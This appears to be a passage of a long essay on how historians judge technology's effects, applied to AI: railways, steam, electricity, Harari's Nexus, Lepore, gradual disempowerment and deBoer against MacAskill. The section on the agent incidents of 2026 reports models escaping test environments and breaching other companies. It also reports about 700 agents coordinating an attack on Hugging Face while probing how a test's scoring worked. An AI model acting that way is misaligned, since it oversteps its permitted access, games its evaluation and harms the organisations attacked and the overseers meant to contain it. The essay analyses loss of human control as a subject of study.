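| Extra wagon journeys | 23 |
| Larger stocks, because boats were slow and canals froze in winter | 48 |
| Canal-building costs that the public had paid | 18 |
| Social saving | 73 |

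The social saving on these routes was 0.6% of national product, which was about $12 billion. Shorter journeys mattered more. Carrying a ton one mile cost about 16.5 cents by wagon and about one cent by train, so without railways, farming for distant markets would have been unprofitable more than about forty miles from a navigable river or canal. Roughly a quarter of American farmland, by value, lay further away than that. But Fogel thought a country without railways would have dug more canals. He mapped 5,000 miles of them, which would have cut the share of land out of reach to 7%.

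Fogel put the loss from doing without railways at less than 3% of national product for farm goods and, in a later estimate, a little under 5% for all freight. With a 5% loss, an economy growing at 4% a year would reach the same output about fifteen months later. He concluded that the railway was very useful but that no single innovation was vital to American growth in the nineteenth century.

### Steam, electricity and the long wait

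In a 2004 paper, the British economic historian Nicholas Crafts used a related method to find out how much steam contributed to growth. He added up the gains from steam engines, and later from railways and steamships. Even a large improvement in a small industry has little effect on overall productivity. If an industry makes up 2% of the economy and its productivity rises by 5% a year, it adds only 0.1% a year to productivity overall.

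| Period in Britain | Steam's contribution to annual growth in output per worker |
|---|---|
| 1760–1800 | 0.01 percentage points |
| 1800–1830 | 0.02 |
| 1830–1850 | 0.20 |
| 1850–1870 | 0.41 |
| 1870–1910 | 0.31 |

Steam made its largest contribution about a century after Watt patented his improved engine in 1769. In 1800 British steam engines supplied roughly 35,000 horsepower, less than a third as much as waterwheels. Early engines burned so much coal that they were profitable mainly at mines or where fuel was cheap. Engineers had to develop efficient high-pressure engines before steam could become the main source of power for factories, railways and ocean shipping.

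Electricity also took decades to change factories. Thomas Edison opened a power station in New York in 1882, but in 1899 electric motors still supplied less than 5% of the power that drove machinery in American factories. The economist Paul David explained the delay in *The Dynamo and the Computer* (1990). In a steam-powered factory, one engine turned shafts under the ceilings, and belts ran from the shafts down to the machines. Owners built factories with several storeys to keep the shafts short, and the whole system had to turn even when only one machine was in use. The first owners to switch to electricity often replaced the engine with one big motor but kept the shafts, which saved little.

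The large savings came when each machine had its own motor. Managers could then arrange machines in the order of the work, put up cheaper single-storey buildings and shut down one section without stopping the rest. But few owners wanted to scrap a factory that still made money, so the change came only as worn-out buildings were replaced. Electric motors did not supply half the power in American factories until around 1920. David estimated that they accounted for about half of the rise in manufacturing productivity growth over the next decade.

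Kishtainy (2025), in *A New Industrial Revolution?*, draws on Crafts to answer Robert Solow's joke that "you can see the computer age everywhere but in the productivity statistics". He writes that the gains from computers came unusually fast compared with those from steam. A technology's small early effect is therefore weak evidence that its effect will stay small. Someone measuring steam's contribution in 1800 would have found almost nothing, thirty years before it rose tenfold.

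### Technologies in use

The British historian David Edgerton thinks people misjudge technology because they date it by its invention. In *The Shock of the Old* (2006), he recommends studying what people actually use, including old and dull things such as corrugated iron and bicycles. The German army invaded the Soviet Union in 1941 with more than 600,000 horses, though histories of inventions present the Second World War as the war of the rocket and the atomic bomb. The V-2 rocket was a remarkable invention but did Germany little good. More people died making it, most of them prisoners working as slave labour, than died when it landed.

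Edgerton also warns against assuming that a widely used technology must be important. Its importance depends on how much worse the alternative would have been, which is the comparison Fogel made for railways. By this standard, a list of new AI models and their test scores is a history of invention that doesn't show what AI has changed. Showing that would require knowing how many schools, offices and hospitals rely on AI, for what tasks, and what they would do without it.

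Edgerton's approach works less well for technologies whose main danger is a rare event. Armies have used atomic bombs in war only twice, far less often than they have used horses, but atomic bombs could kill hundreds of millions of people in an afternoon. His method is therefore a good way to judge whether AI has transformed ordinary work, but it doesn't help much in judging whether AI could cause human extinction.

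### What small numbers can hide

Fogel's method assumes that boats and wagons could have provided much the same service as trains. This is reasonable for wheat but less so for fresh beef, which trains carried from Chicago to New York in ice-cooled cars and which might have rotted on a canal boat. When a technology makes a new product possible, it is hard to estimate what that product would have cost without it.

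The method also leaves out much of what happens later. Railways let manufacturers sell to the whole country, so factories grew and people moved to be near them. The economists Richard Hornbeck and Martin Rotemberg included some of these effects and estimated that American productivity in 1890 would have been more than a quarter lower without railways. Their figure is much larger than Fogel's, partly because they found many places where extra manufacturing was worth more than it cost, so expanding it there brought gains beyond cheaper freight. Both estimates are for the United States in 1890 without railways, but they are based on different assumptions about how the rest of the economy would have responded.

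Even if Fogel and Crafts were right about each technology, the Industrial Revolution would still be a break in human history. Suppose that fifty inventions each add 0.03 percentage points a year to growth. Together they add 1.5 points, enough to multiply income per person by nearly twenty in two centuries. Removing any one of them would lower income at the end by only about 6%, so each invention would look dispensable on its own.

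Around 1800 about a third of children in Britain died before the age of five, and now about one in 250 does. Over the same period, the share of British workers in farming fell from roughly a third to about one in a hundred. People who lived through the start of these changes found them hard to see. Thomas Malthus and David Ricardo, two of the best economists of the early nineteenth century, expected scarce land to keep most people poor.

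Kishtainy suggests that AI may also be "a new method of invention", a way of finding new ideas. If so, comparing it with a single machine such as the railway could be misleading. In the example of the fifty inventions, a method that doubled the contribution of each would raise growth from 1.5% to 3% a year. A historian who removed the inventions one at a time would miss the method's effect. This makes a break in growth possible but not likely, since it depends on how much AI speeds up research.

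Averages that change slowly can hide people whose lives change very fast. In the late eighteenth century, spinning machines made yarn cheap, and weavers who worked on handlooms at home did well. Around 1800 many earned more than twenty shillings a week, but by 1830 their pay had fallen to about six. Britain had roughly 240,000 handloom cotton weavers in the early 1820s and a few thousand by the early 1860s. Kishtainy describes the families Friedrich Engels saw in Manchester, who worked up to eighteen hours a day as power looms took over one kind of cloth after another.

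Power looms were only one cause of the hand weavers' decline. Weavers' pay had already fallen by more than half by 1820, when Britain had only about 14,000 power looms. Weaving was easy to learn, so the good wages of the 1790s had drawn in far too many people, and soldiers looking for work after the wars with France made the crowding worse. Parliament also refused the weavers' appeals for a minimum wage. The power loom ended the trade, but a determinist who blamed it for the whole collapse would repeat the mistake made about the cotton picker.

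The economic historian Robert Allen found a similar delay for British workers in general. Between 1780 and 1840, output per worker rose by 46% while real wages rose by only 12%. Wages caught up after the middle of the nineteenth century. The economists Daron Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo explain such periods with two opposite effects. Machines take over some tasks, which reduces the demand for labour, but they also lead to new tasks that people do better, such as repairing engines or connecting telephone calls. The new tasks may come too late to help people hurt by the loss of the old ones, such as a weaver who was thirty in 1810 and sixty when wages began to catch up.

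### What historians infer for AI

In a 2018 *New York Times* essay, *It's Not Technology That's Disrupting Our Jobs*, Louis Hyman, a historian of American work, argued that people usually reorganise work before new technology arrives. English employers gathered workers into workshops and divided up their tasks before they had steam power. American companies began replacing permanent staff with temporary workers decades before ride-hailing apps existed. On this view, AI will replace workers most where employers have already broken jobs into simple, separate tasks.

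Hyman makes a convincing case about the order of events but offers less evidence about their size. Workshops without engines could never have produced cloth as cheaply as the mills did. The atomic bomb doesn't fit his pattern, since governments had to rethink war after building it. His examples are a good reason to doubt that AI alone will determine who has secure work, but they don't show that its effects must be small.

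Angus Burgin, a historian of ideas at Johns Hopkins University, describes an earlier argument over machines and jobs in *Market Politics in an Age of Automation* (2019). In March 1964 a group of American scientists, economists and activists sent President Lyndon Johnson a memorandum called *The Triple Revolution*. They warned that computers and automatic machines would soon produce almost unlimited goods with very little human labour, and called for a guaranteed income for everyone. US unemployment then fell from 5.2% in 1964 to 3.5% in 1969. The signatories were wrong about the speed of change, but heavy government spending and the Vietnam War also created jobs, so those five years do not prove that machines can never replace most human labour.

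Kishtainy expects AI to raise productivity sooner than steam or electricity did, though perhaps without the spectacular growth some enthusiasts predict. He doubts that it will make human workers obsolete, because so much of the economy is physical and machines would have to learn tasks such as cutting hair and comforting a crying toddler. He bases this argument on how far AI has to go rather than on historical evidence, and it would weaken if robots learned such tasks. He also thinks governments can steer the technology if they find the will, a view close to that of Smith's historians.

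In 1973, eleven years after his book on the stirrup, Lynn White was much more reluctant to predict. He wrote that historians cannot give specific answers about the effects of new technology, because history deals with events that do not repeat. He thought historians could still help the people who assess new machines by showing how complicated the effects of old ones had been and by suggesting questions those people would otherwise miss.

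## Whether AI differs from earlier tools because it can act

Harari denies that AI is a tool in the same sense as stirrups, printing presses and railways, which did nothing until somebody used them. Anyone who compares AI with them assumes that it is. In *Nexus* (2024), his history of information from the Stone Age to the present, he argues that AI is the first technology that can make decisions itself, and that people could therefore lose control of the institutions they depend on. His argument supports "the end of human history" in the sense of a loss of human control. It bears only indirectly on extinction, and not at all on whether the economy will grow faster.

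### The argument of *Nexus*

Shortly before the American election of 2024, Harari explained the argument to the magazine editor Nathan Gardels, in *AI Will Take Over Human Systems From Within*. In steps, it runs:

1. (History) People are powerful because they can cooperate in very large numbers.
2. (History) Strangers cooperate on that scale through shared stories, such as religions and nations, and through records, such as laws and tax registers.
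3. (History) Every earlier technology needed a person to decide how to use it.
4. (Machines) AI can make decisions, and it can also produce stories and records.
5. (Machines and people) Banks, armies and governments are letting AI make more and more of their decisions.
6. (Conclusion) So control of these networks can pass from people to AI.

Historians can check the claims about the past but have no special authority on what machines can do. The conclusion is only that control *can* pass to AI, and Harari told Gardels that nothing about the outcome is predetermined.

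To show why stories matter, he imagines a brilliant physicist who wants to build an atomic bomb. She needs miners, engineers and farmers to feed them, and they all need a reason to take part, such as a faith or a national cause. He says physicists in Iran, Israel and the Soviet Union took their orders from experts in ideology. On this view, a machine that could write a convincing ideology would have more power than one that only knew physics.

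Harari uses a lawyer to explain how software with no body could have power. On the savannah, the best corporate tax lawyer in the United States is weaker than any lion. Inside the legal system, she is more powerful than all the lions together, because she knows how to use it. He therefore thinks films about robot armies have misled people, and expects "AI bureaucrats" to decide who gets a loan, a job or a university place. Australian Book Review quotes an example from *Nexus* of a facial recognition system in Iran that texts a warning to women seen without headscarves in their cars. It sends the warning within seconds, before any official could review it.

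According to CleanTechnica's summary of his views (2024), Harari thinks computers are not yet powerful enough to escape human control completely, and that humanity could still build institutions to regulate them if it united.

### Tools, officials and slave soldiers

Earlier tools generally needed a person to make the decisions. A land mine is a partial exception, since a soldier chooses where to bury it but not who will step on it thirty years later.

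Robodebt, an Australian welfare scheme that Australian Book Review mentions beside the Iranian system, is a bigger exception. It used a simple formula, not the flawed AI algorithms that the magazine blames. The formula spread a person's yearly income evenly over 26 fortnights and compared the result with the benefits they had claimed. Someone who earned A$26,000 in the first half of the year, then lost the job and lived on benefits, would appear to have earned A$1,000 every fortnight. The scheme then billed them for benefits they had been entitled to. In 2020 the government agreed to repay A$721 million to about 373,000 people. A formula with no intelligence had in effect taken over official decisions, and people regained control of them, although some victims had waited years.

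If AI makes decisions, the telegraph is a poor comparison. Rulers have long delegated decisions to other people, and some of those people took over. The sultans of Egypt bought enslaved boys and trained them as soldiers, known as Mamluks. In 1250 the Mamluks killed the sultan, and they ruled Egypt until 1517. Harari makes the same point about Rome, where no emperor fell to a democratic revolution but dozens fell to generals, governors and relatives, and he advises today's dictators not to rush to adopt AI.

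A company can also be this kind of agent. Britain chartered the East India Company to trade, and by 1765 the company was collecting Bengal's taxes. Parliament began to regulate it in 1773 but did not end its rule in India until 1858.

Most officials and armies obey, so the base rate of takeover in this reference class is far from 100%, though also far from the roughly zero rate for tools such as telegraphs and railways. But wages, families and fear of prison help keep human agents loyal, and nobody yet knows what would do the same for AI.

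Harari's account of how information shaped past societies is less reliable. Reason's *The Fantastical Scenarios of Yuval Noah Harari* criticizes him for blaming the fall of the Roman Republic on poor information networks and leaving out failed land reform. It adds that Julius Caesar became dictator partly because the networks worked so well. The reports he sent home during nine years of fighting in Gaul kept him famous in Rome. This is a good criticism of Harari as a historian of Rome, but his argument about AI needs only the claim that large societies depend on shared stories and records, which few historians would dispute.

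### How easily stories change minds

Reason's reviewer also thinks Harari exaggerates how easily anyone can manipulate people. Harari uses the spread of QAnon, an American conspiracy theory, as a warning of what AI could do. The reviewer replies that QAnon attracted only some of the people already inclined to believe such things, so it doesn't show that machines could convert everybody else.

One experiment suggests that beliefs are less fixed than this. In 2024 the psychologists Thomas Costello, Gordon Pennycook and David Rand published a study of 2,190 Americans who believed a conspiracy theory. Each had a short written conversation with a version of GPT-4, which tried to argue them out of it. Their belief fell by about a fifth on average, and it was still lower two months later. But most of them still leaned towards the theory afterwards, and most of what the program told them was true.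 The study shows that AI can shift stubborn opinions somewhat, which is far short of the power Harari fears.

Harari's main evidence from the past is social media. Companies set their algorithms to keep people on the site for longer, and the algorithms learned to do this by promoting anger and fear, which nobody had asked for. He calls the damage to democracies a catastrophe that has already happened, but the size of the damage is uncertain. During the 2020 American election, researchers working with Meta gave thousands of Facebook and Instagram users a chronological feed instead of one chosen by the algorithm. After three months, these users were spending less time on the sites but were no less polarised. The experiment could not show what would happen if everybody's feed changed, or if the change lasted ten years.

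### Ferguson, Immerwahr and the historians who accept a break

In *The Doom Nexus* (2025), Niall Ferguson, a Scottish historian of finance and empire, calls Harari a historian turned prophet and says his alarm about AI is based on shallow scholarship. Ferguson thinks doom is why *Sapiens* has sold over 25 million copies. He notes that Harari warned of ecological ruin in *Sapiens* but of information technology in his next book, *Homo Deus*. This makes Harari a less trustworthy forecaster, but it doesn't settle whether a machine can make decisions.

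Ferguson has himself treated AI as something new. His April 2023 Bloomberg column was headlined "The Aliens Have Landed, and We Created Them", which is very close to Harari's description of AI as an alien intelligence. He also wrote the foreword to *Genesis* (2024), a book on AI by Henry Kissinger, Eric Schmidt and Craig Mundie. He seems to object more to Harari's scholarship than to the idea that AI is a break with the past.

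Kissinger, who studied nineteenth-century diplomacy before he became US secretary of state, argued in his 2018 essay *How the Enlightenment Ends* that AI differs from ordinary automation. Automation finds better means to a goal that people have set, he wrote, whereas AI sets its own goals. The Stanford historian Ian Morris also predicted a break with the past, in 2010, but he based his forecast on an index of social development. The index had risen from about 4 points near the end of the last ice age to about 900 in the year 2000, and would pass 5,000 around 2103 if the trend continued. He expected this century to bring either a transformation of humanity or a collapse. His forecast has the same weaknesses as others that extrapolate a trend, and it does not depend on whether AI can act.

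Daniel Immerwahr, a historian at Northwestern University, is less concerned with whether Harari is right than whether he is helpful. In *Yuval Noah Harari's Apocalyptic Vision*, Immerwahr (2024) describes Silicon Valley's admiration for Harari. Bill Gates endorsed *Sapiens*, and Jeff Bezos had two of Harari's books on a nearly bare shelf behind him when he testified to Congress by video. In a passage quoted by The Week, Immerwahr grants that Harari "writes well at the scale of the species". But at that scale "humanity" loses control to "AI", and the companies that build it are hard to see. According to the abstract of the same review, printed in The Atlantic as *A Brief History of Yuval Noah Harari* (2024), Harari offers no specific solutions and does not actively oppose AI development. Immerwahr suggests using antitrust law and stricter regulation against the companies.

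Harari does make a few proposals, including a ban on bots that pretend to be human, though Reason's reviewer finds them strangely muted for someone so alarmed. Immerwahr's complaint doesn't refute the argument of *Nexus*, but it does cast doubt on Harari's reply to people who say they could always pull the plug. He told Gardels that nobody could have pulled the plug on the Industrial Revolution either. That is true, but governments did regulate it. Britain opened its first coal-fired power station for the public in 1882 and closed its last in 2024 while keeping its electricity supply. The example also shows how slow regulation can be, since people had complained about London's smoke for centuries.

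### Lepore on who holds the power

Jill Lepore, a Harvard historian who won the 2026 Pulitzer Prize for History, agrees with Harari that machines threaten government by consent but disagrees about who gains. Her book *The Rise and Fall of the Artificial State* (August 2026) defines an artificial state as "the rule of humans by machines manufactured by corporations" (quoted in Szalai, 2026, *Rule by automation*).

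Lepore thinks most of the artificial state came about through sensible steps. The US government began using tabulating machines for the census around 1890, gave people Social Security numbers in the 1930s, and later put veterans' benefits on computers. Pollsters switched from knocking on doors to telephoning. In *Author Jill Lepore discusses new book, 'The Rise and Fall of the Artificial State'* (Martin, 2026), she calls such changes harmless and says most of the artificial state arose by accident. But in *The Rise and Fall of the Artificial State (w/ Jill Lepore)* (Hedges, 2026), she says that in this century a few men who run huge companies have set out to replace democratic states with their own rule.

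Her best example is public debate, which once depended on many independent printers and now happens largely on platforms owned by a few companies. In Aventine's *The Uncertainty Boom* (2026), she also gives weaker examples. Facebook set up a "supreme court" to rule on posts, and Anthropic wrote a "constitution" for its AI model, but she accepts that these are partly symbolic.

Lepore calls it a fallacy to think that technology drives change. ArtsJournal's *The New Yorker’s Jill Lepore Talks About The Age Of Explaining Things* quotes her as saying that this belief "renders force and power invisible", because people drive the technology. She makes the same point with Nick Bostrom's thought experiment about a robot that is told to make as many paper clips as possible and kills everyone in its way. In Scientific American's *Silicon Valley reads a lot of science fiction*, she repeats the science-fiction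 writer Ted Chiang's reply that the modern corporation already pursues one goal without pity. Chiang sees no particular reason for a robot to behave that way unless such a corporation programs it to.

If Lepore is right, most people are losing control to a few others, but humanity as a whole has not lost it in the way Harari means. That would be a disaster for democracy, though people have overthrown some of history's many oligarchies. However, if a handful of owners govern through machines and then come to rely on the machines' judgement, they could lose control too, as the sultans did.

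Lepore believes people can still refuse. In Harvard FAS's *Jill Lepore on history, dangers of ‘the artificial state’*, she said that the outcome is "not foreordained" and that citizens are complicit when they post about politics instead of voting in person. She points to the fight over data centres, the large buildings of computers that AI needs. In 2026, American voters in both parties turned against officials who had approved the centres. In LaPresse's *AI, Premio Pulitzer Lepore* (2026), she said she has more hope in the European Union than in the US government as a check on AI companies, though she wondered whether that hope was misplaced.

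Jaron Lanier, a computer scientist at Microsoft, adds a practical reason to prefer her way of talking. He told Read (*Jaron Lanier*, 2023) that calling AI an alien intelligence paralyses people, and that they would have more options if they saw it as a new form of human collaboration, built from what people have written and made. But he has also said that people could destroy themselves with the technology.

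Some uses of AI are easier to refuse than others. Anyone can leave Facebook, but a person who needs a mortgage can't opt out of the software that scores the application. Most of Harari's examples are like the mortgage software, so voters or institutions would have to refuse them. Even people with formal power can fail to enforce a decision. In November 2023 OpenAI's board dismissed its chief executive, Sam Altman, but he returned within five days, after most of the staff threatened to leave. Humans decided the whole dispute, but the board, which the company's rules had put in charge, lost.

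The book's title refers to a fall as well as a rise. According to Szalai, Lepore considers the fall inevitable, largely because the billionaires only half understand what they are doing. Lepore also writes that nobody should trust historians to make predictions.

### The comparison with epidemics

Fear of human extinction is older than fear of intelligent machines. Lepore traces it to Mary Shelley's novel *The Last Man* (1826), in which a plague kills everyone except the narrator. Europeans had only recently learned that species could become extinct, and then that people sometimes caused it. Lepore told Aventine that Europeans went on to imagine inventing machines that would do to humans what humans had done to other animals. She also thinks safety makes people more anxious. Parents worry about more things now, she says, because they no longer expect to lose a child.

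The comparison with epidemics is only partly reassuring. No plague has wiped out humanity, but the influenza of 1918 killed perhaps fifty million people. Doctors warned of another pandemic for years before 2020, and they were right. Epidemics also show that a danger can spread widely without anyone deciding that it should.

### Gradual disempowerment

The best reply to Lepore accepts almost everything she says about how the artificial state arose. In January 2025 the AI researcher Jan Kulveit and five co-authors published *Gradual Disempowerment*, which describes how people could lose control without any machine seizing it. Their argument can be put in four steps:

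1. States, companies and cultures have served people fairly well partly because they needed people, as workers, taxpayers, soldiers and customers, and because they needed their consent.
2. AI may come to do most of this work better or more cheaply.
3. Each organisation then has a good reason to hand over a little more, and competition punishes those that don't.
4. As institutions need people less, people lose the means to make institutions serve them, perhaps for good.

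There is good historical evidence for the first step. Charles I of England ruled for eleven years without a parliament, then called one in 1640 because he needed money to fight the Scots. Britain gave the vote to almost all adult men, and to many women, in 1918, after a war that had needed millions of soldiers and factory workers. On this account, Lepore is right that people can withhold their cooperation, but this only works while somebody needs it. A strike does little to threaten an employer who was about to replace the workers anyway.

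An invented example shows why sensible people might let this happen. Suppose a million organisations can each save $100,000 a year by delegating a task to AI. Suppose also that each decision to delegate weakens people's control over institutions, doing $1 million of harm spread evenly over all the organisations. Each organisation that delegates gains $100,000 and suffers only $1 of the harm it causes. But when all of them delegate, each suffers $1 million of harm and ends up $900,000 worse off.

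Pollution has the same structure, and laws have reduced it. The argument therefore shows only that people could lose control unless they act together while they still have the means. People did act together in the data-centre fights Lepore describes, although many of the voters were probably thinking about noise, land and electricity bills.

Pensioners are a problem for the argument. In rich democracies, most people over seventy do no paid work and receive more from the state than they pay in, yet governments treat them rather well. They have votes, and their children would object if the state abandoned them. Laws and sympathy can evidently protect people whose labour nobody needs. Kulveit and his co-authors could reply that pensioners are a minority in a society that still depends on everybody else, and that nobody has seen what happens when almost everyone is in their position.

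### States that live on oil

States funded by natural resources are the closest test of this argument. A government with enough oil doesn't need to tax its citizens, so if the argument is right, it will listen to them less. Michael Ross, an American political scientist, compared 113 countries between 1971 and 1997 and found that those more dependent on oil were less democratic. But many oil states were autocracies before they found oil, and in 2011 Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo, who followed countries over much longer periods, found no sign that resource wealth made them more authoritarian.

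Individual cases point in different directions.

| State | Government when the oil money came | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Norway | Long-established democracy | Still a democracy, with high taxes and a fund of about two trillion dollars |
| Kuwait | Ruling emir, later with an elected parliament | Citizens pay no income tax; the emir suspended parliament in 2024 |
| Equatorial Guinea | Dictatorship | Same president since 1979; most people stayed poor |
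| Iran under the last shah | Monarch with few checks on him | Strikes and mass protest overthrew him in 1979 |

Norway gives reason to hope that institutions can survive once the state no longer needs every taxpayer. It had courts, parties and a free press before the oil came in, and today's democracies would likewise have them before AI. Equatorial Guinea shows what can happen where people start without such protection.

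The Gulf monarchies don't fit the simplest version of the argument, because they spend heavily on citizens whose taxes they don't need. In 2011, as protests spread through the Arab world, Saudi Arabia's king announced about $130 billion of new spending on housing, jobs and wages. So the citizens still had some leverage, because their rulers had reason to fear revolt.

Iran shows how much leverage people can have even in an oil state. In the autumn of 1978 about 37,000 oil workers, roughly one Iranian in a thousand, went on strike and cut production from about six million barrels a day to about 1.5 million. The following February the army declared itself neutral, and the shah's government fell. People's influence depended much more on whether anyone could quickly replace them than on their share of the work. People could therefore keep their influence for a long time while AI took over one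 task after another, then lose it suddenly when machines took over the last essential ones.

Rulers of oil states have always needed engineers and soldiers. If AI could ever do the work of both, rulers would no longer need them, and the record of oil states would probably understate the danger. But that record is fairly reassuring about countries that are already democratic if AI remains less capable than that.

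### The agent incidents of 2026

Harari's claim that AI can make decisions was mostly a matter of definition when he wrote *Nexus*, but in 2026 there was more evidence to judge it by. Finn (2026), in *The Science Fictional Politics of Governing Artificial Intelligence*, mentions models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google that got out of their test environments and broke into other companies' systems. The best-documented case is the July attack on Hugging Face. METR, which tests AI systems, investigated the attack and reported in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) that about 1,200 OpenAI agents, which were supposed to be isolated, had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 of them had joined the attack.

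No person chose the target or approved the plan, which is strong evidence against the view that AI only carries out human decisions. Hedges goes further and says the agents replaced their assigned goals with goals of their own. But in METR's account, the agents seemed mainly to be trying to find out how the test's scoring program worked, so their goal grew out of the task people had given them. In Kissinger's terms, they chose the means, but it's doubtful that they chose the end. That doubt matters less than it sounds, because choosing the means is also a decision, as it is when an employee breaks into an office to find out how her boss calculates her bonus.

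People also made the decisions that led to these incidents. They built the agents, set the tests and were responsible for keeping them isolated. Anthropic said in July that its models had breached three organisations during badly configured tests going back to April, Anadolu Agency reported. Lepore would probably see this as a reason to hold the companies to account. She told Hedges that they should not run such risky technology without public oversight.

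The incidents provide much less evidence about lasting control. According to the *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026), the attack on Hugging Face ran from 11 to 13 July, and OpenAI worked out on 20 July that its own agents were probably responsible. A week is a long time for a company not to know what its agents have done, but OpenAI then moved to contain them, and it could pause some training because little outside the company depended on that training.

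Harari told Gardels that people could shut down a single unauthorised agent, even one trying to launch nuclear missiles. He worries about the billions of *authorised* systems that hospitals, schools and armies may be unable to switch off. The war in Gaza shows how hard it can be to tell whether people still make the decisions in such a system. Harari has heard two accounts of how the Israeli army uses AI to find targets there. In one, officers bomb what the machine picks out, with very little review. In the other, analysts check each target thoroughly. He says he does not know which to believe, and that the practice probably varied during the war.

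Dependence is easier to measure. In July 2024 a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers, and airlines and hospitals had to cancel flights and appointments. No AI was involved, and many of those affected had never heard of CrowdStrike. A hospital that wants to know how far it depends on AI could switch off its AI systems for a day, with staff standing by, and list the tasks that staff can no longer do.

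## Whether it is improbable that we live at the turning point

Immerwahr's review of Harari prompted an objection that does not depend on what machines can do. In *The Temporal Copernican Principle* (2024), the American essayist Freddie deBoer asked how likely it is that the most important period in human existence happens to fall within Harari's lifetime. He asked this of everyone who expects civilisation to change beyond recognition soon, so it applies to predictions of extinction, loss of human control and a break in growth.

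The name comes from cosmology, where scientists assume that people do not observe the universe from a privileged place. DeBoer wants a similar assumption about time, and relies on these premises:

1. One lifetime is a tiny share of human existence.
2. People naturally overrate the importance of their own time.
3. Without extraordinary evidence, we should therefore assume that our time is ordinary.
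4. So we should strongly doubt anyone who claims that AI is about to make it decisive.

He accepts that people could live in a special time. His complaint is that Harari, Kurzweil, Fukuyama and many others assume it too easily.

### Years, people or progress

DeBoer takes 250,000 years as the age of the species, adds a cautious 50,000 years to come, and assumes Harari will live 100 years. He gives the result as ".33%". But 100 ÷ 300,000 is 0.033%, as Scott Alexander noted in his reply, *Contra DeBoer On Temporal Copernicanism*. The error makes deBoer's case look ten times weaker than it is on his own assumptions.

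A bigger problem is that he counts years, so a year with five million people alive has the same weight as one with eight billion. *How Many People Have Ever Lived on Earth?*, by the American demographic research organisation PRB, estimates that about 117 billion people had been born by 2022. The 7.96 billion alive that year were 6.8% of the total. With the more recent figure of 8.2 billion alive, the share is 7.0%.

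Nobody recorded births for more than 99% of human existence, so any estimate of how many people have ever lived is rough. Scientific American's *How Many People Have Ever Lived on Earth?* gives 93 billion if the count starts 50,000 years ago instead of about 200,000. It gives more than 140 billion when a simpler method, devised by school pupils, is applied to the same data. People alive today would then be 8.8% or 5.9% of everyone born so far, and both shares are far above 0.033%.

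The difference is even larger for a whole lifetime. On PRB's figures, the life of someone who lives from 1950 to 2050 will overlap with those of the 2.5 billion people alive at the start and about 12.9 billion born over the next century. Together they make up 13% of everyone born by 2050.

This comparison is a little unfair to deBoer because his 300,000 years include the future and the 13% does not. Another 50,000 years at about 135 million births a year would add 6.75 trillion people to the total and reduce the share from 13% to about 0.2%. The result therefore depends more on whether we count people who do not yet exist than on whether we count years or births.

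Alexander thinks the right unit depends on the event. The chance of an asteroid strike doesn't depend on how many people are alive, so it should be measured in years. The greatest playwright is more likely to live when there are more people. Inventions depend on how fast technology is advancing, which we can measure only indirectly. He applies several measures to deBoer's lifetime so far. One is world output, which has tripled in that time from about $40 trillion a year to $120 trillion.

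| What one counts | Share within the lifetime | What it might suit |
|---|---|---|
| Years, including 50,000 to come | 0.03% | The largest asteroid strike |
| People so far | 7% (those alive now) | The greatest playwright |
| Rise in yearly output, in dollars | 67% | Little, since it makes a small improvement to a modern tractor look bigger than farming |
| Rise in output, in proportion | 20% | The most important invention so far |
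| Rise in productivity, in proportion | 15% | The same |

The 20% figure depends on where the record begins. If the record starts in 10,000 BCE, with output of $1.6 billion (the estimate Roodman used), one tripling would be about 10% of all proportional growth.

Alexander settles on a 15% chance that the most important technological advance so far would fall in deBoer's lifetime. To apply this to AI, he borrows Hanson's definition of a singularity as an economic change as large as farming or industry. There have been two of those, so he doubles the figure to about 30%. This estimate of the chance of a break in growth is rough because it relies on two events. It is also partly circular, because economists recognise those events by the growth they caused, and Alexander uses growth to measure how much progress a lifetime contains.

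Alexander offers 7% for an apocalypse, much more tentatively. If everyone died tomorrow, 7% of all the people who ever lived would have been right to expect the end in their lifetimes. But that share is the same whether the chance of everyone dying tomorrow is high or tiny, and he admits that he does not know how to turn it into a forecast.

In *To Learn to Live in a Mundane Universe*, deBoer answered that by this reasoning people in the 1810s, 1860s or 1910s had as much reason to think their times were extraordinary. He also thinks progress has slowed since about 1970. An American from 1910 would have found 1960 transformed, with electric light, refrigerators and indoor plumbing in most homes, whereas someone who skipped from 1960 to 2010 would have recognised nearly everything. The share of babies who died in their first year fell from about 15% to 2.6% between 1910 and 1960, then to 0.6%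 by 2010.

The slowdown is a good reason to distrust charts in which progress keeps accelerating. But the example of people in the 1810s does little to support deBoer's argument. An English weaver who thought in 1815 that life was changing as never before would have been right, and would have been wrong only to think that no later change could matter as much.

### The most influential people ever

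The Scottish philosopher William MacAskill makes the argument more carefully in an online post, *Are we living at the most influential time in history?* (2019), which he developed into a paper, *Are we living at the hinge of history?* (2020). He disputes the philosopher Derek Parfit's remark that "we live during the hinge of history". People who agree with Parfit usually think either that humanity faces an unusually high risk of extinction until it learns to manage its new weapons, or that someone will soon use a technology such as AI to fix the world's values permanently.

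MacAskill defines influence as the good a person can expect to do by spending a given amount of resources now instead of investing them for later. Influence therefore depends on knowledge as well as opportunity. A hunter-gatherer whose choice of valley happened to decide the fate of the species would not count as influential, because he could not have known that it would. MacAskill tests the claim that we are among the most influential people, say the top million, out of an astronomical number who will ever live.

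He needs a prior, the probability one gives a claim before looking at the particular evidence for it. His rule for setting it is to treat oneself as a random member of the whole population. For example, a randomly chosen Scot has a 100 in 5.4 million chance of being one of the hundred funniest people in Scotland.

The population has to include future people because the claim is partly about them. Parfit thought our time mattered so much because our choices could decide whether humanity lasts for billions of years. To be among the most influential people ever, we would have to outrank everyone who lives in that time. If Earth stays habitable for a billion years with a billion people in each century, ten thousand trillion people are still to come. MacAskill also considers a much smaller population of a hundred trillion. With that population, the chance of being among the million most influential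 people is 1 in 100 million, and it is lower with more people.

Unlikely things happen all the time. Any particular order of a shuffled pack of cards has a chance of about 1 in 10⁶⁸, yet we don't doubt the order we see. But if the cards come out sorted by suit and rank, we suspect that nobody shuffled them. MacAskill thinks we should be similarly suspicious of the belief that we live at the hinge of history, because a mistake in our reasoning is a much more likely explanation. We notice the events around us more than distant ones, and people who want action on a danger have a motive to exaggerate it.

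Others have also felt that they lived at a turning point. MacAskill quotes Li Si, who urged the ruler of Qin to conquer the rest of China in the third century BCE because "this is the one moment in ten thousand ages". The Qin dynasty collapsed about fifteen years after the conquest. But Li Si was partly right, because later dynasties kept much of the Qin system of government for two thousand years.

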